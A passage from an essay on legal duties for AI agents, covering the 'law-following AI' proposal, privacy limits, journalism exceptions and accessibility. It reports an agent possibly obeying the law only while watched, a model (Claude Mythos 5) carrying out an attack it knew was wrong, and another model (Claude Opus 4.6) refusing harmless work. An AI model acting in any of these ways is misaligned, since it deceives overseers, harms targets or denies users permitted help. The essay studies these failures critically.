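The duties discussed so far all fall on people and companies. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) proposes that the law also impose duties directly on AI agents and require developers to design agents that refuse illegal orders. The proposal concerns future agents that can do anything at a computer as competently as a human expert. A law-following agent would be loyal to its user only within the law. The paper calls an agent that serves its user regardless of the law an "AI henchman".

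Earlier scholars mostly imagined programmers translating a few legal rules into code, which works badly for laws that depend on interpretation. O'Keefe and colleagues argue that language models have removed this obstacle because they can read statutes and cases, reason about them and look up changes. They point out that AI companies already instruct their agents to follow the law. Corporations are also a precedent for giving duties to something that is not human.

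The case that O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan (2025) make in *AI Agents Must Follow the Law* is strongest for governments. A state that staffed its agencies with software that obeys every order would lose the check that comes from officials who refuse unlawful ones. Holding the people in charge liable afterwards helps less there, because legal immunities often protect officials and the state. O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan therefore want proof that an agent will obey the law, even when instructed not to, before it receives any government power. Such a police agent would refuse to open a suspect's mailbox without a warrant and, after *Chatrie*, to pull phone location records without one.

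The proposal adds less to the other constraints, because O'Keefe and colleagues concentrate on high-stakes settings and on core constitutional and criminal law, and much of the data collection that worries people is lawful in the United States. In California, an agent that obeyed every law could still compile the landlord's file on the woman with epilepsy from open pages. It would also have to decide what to do where judges disagree, as they do about blocks and robots.txt.

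Hernandez Delgado (2025), in *The Law-Following AI Framework*, accepts that an agent could bear duties without becoming a legal person but doubts that developers can make it keep them. An agent might appear to obey the law during testing and stop obeying it when oversight weakens. Tests of Claude Mythos 5 support her doubt, because the model could explain why an attack was wrong and still carried it out.

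Companies might also use an agent's duties to escape their own, by arguing that only the agent broke the law. O'Keefe and colleagues propose these duties as a complement to liability for developers, deployers and users. A legislature that adopted the proposal would need to specify in the statute that the agent's duties don't replace that liability. The idea is still at the research stage. The Institute for Law & AI, where three of the four co-authors work, published the proceedings of a 2025 workshop on it.

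### Would these constraints make agents useless?

An agent that is too cautious about rules may refuse harmless work, as Claude Opus 4.6 did when Imperial and colleagues told it to ignore websites' terms. Users it refuses will switch to a less careful tool, which doesn't help the people whose data is at stake.

That failure came from a model reacting to the wording of a request. The same model was much more selective when it had each site's rules, so specific constraints should cause fewer pointless refusals than a general instruction to be careful. Asking users why they want the information is often better than refusing. If a woman wants to know whether the man she is meeting on Friday has a record of violence, she has a good reason to search, and an agent can look for court records under his name without collecting his family photographs. Some users will lie about their reasons, and the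 agent will rarely be able to tell. The question still stops people who had not thought about what they were asking for, and it leaves evidence against those who lied.

Journalists and researchers have a more serious complaint. A reporter investigating someone who owns two hundred flats through a dozen companies needs to combine property registers, court files and social media posts, and the owner would prefer to be treated as a "private individual". But the constraint applies only where there is no legal basis, and European law makes exceptions for journalism and research. Americans have considerable freedom to gather and publish lawfully obtained facts. A newspaper could also arrange with a developer for looser default settings and take responsibility for how its reporters use them.

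Freelancers and amateur investigators would find such an arrangement harder to get, and those who expose powerful people often have no institution behind them. Developers could reduce the damage by having agents give more weight to the subject of a search than to the searcher's credentials, since an agent can usually tell a landlord's business dealings from private details such as where his daughter goes to school.

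Agents need a stricter rule for false identities. Undercover reporters sometimes join closed groups under assumed names, and editors approve this when the story is important enough. That decision should stay with people who can weigh the story against the deception and answer for it afterwards. If an agent invents a persona because its task seems to require one, no such person has made the decision.

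Holding agents to stricter limits than people may also seem unfair, since the landlord could have searched for the woman's name online himself and read her post. Pattison and colleagues start from a strong presumption that an agent may do what its user is entitled to do, although they accept extra limits where agents create concrete risks. But for single errands, most of the constraints only repeat limits that the user already faces. People too may not borrow a login without permission, pose as a patient to enter a closed group or secretly record a call in California.

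The constraints on an agent are stricter where it can do what a person could not. No landlord would read 12 years of an applicant's posts, and few could identify the author of a pseudonymous account. The law never had to forbid either because people lacked the time. If software removes that limit and the rules stay the same, the person searching gains a new power over the person searched for. A rule for agents can therefore be stricter than the rule for people and still let users do everything they could do before.

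That reasoning does not work for every constraint. Someone who is blind or cannot use a mouse may depend on an agent to shop or fill in a form, much as a patient depends on the surrogate in Pattison and colleagues' comparison. If the agent stops at a block, its user loses access that other customers have, and telling the user to visit the site in person does not restore it. A website that blocks agents should have to offer these users another way to do the same thing.
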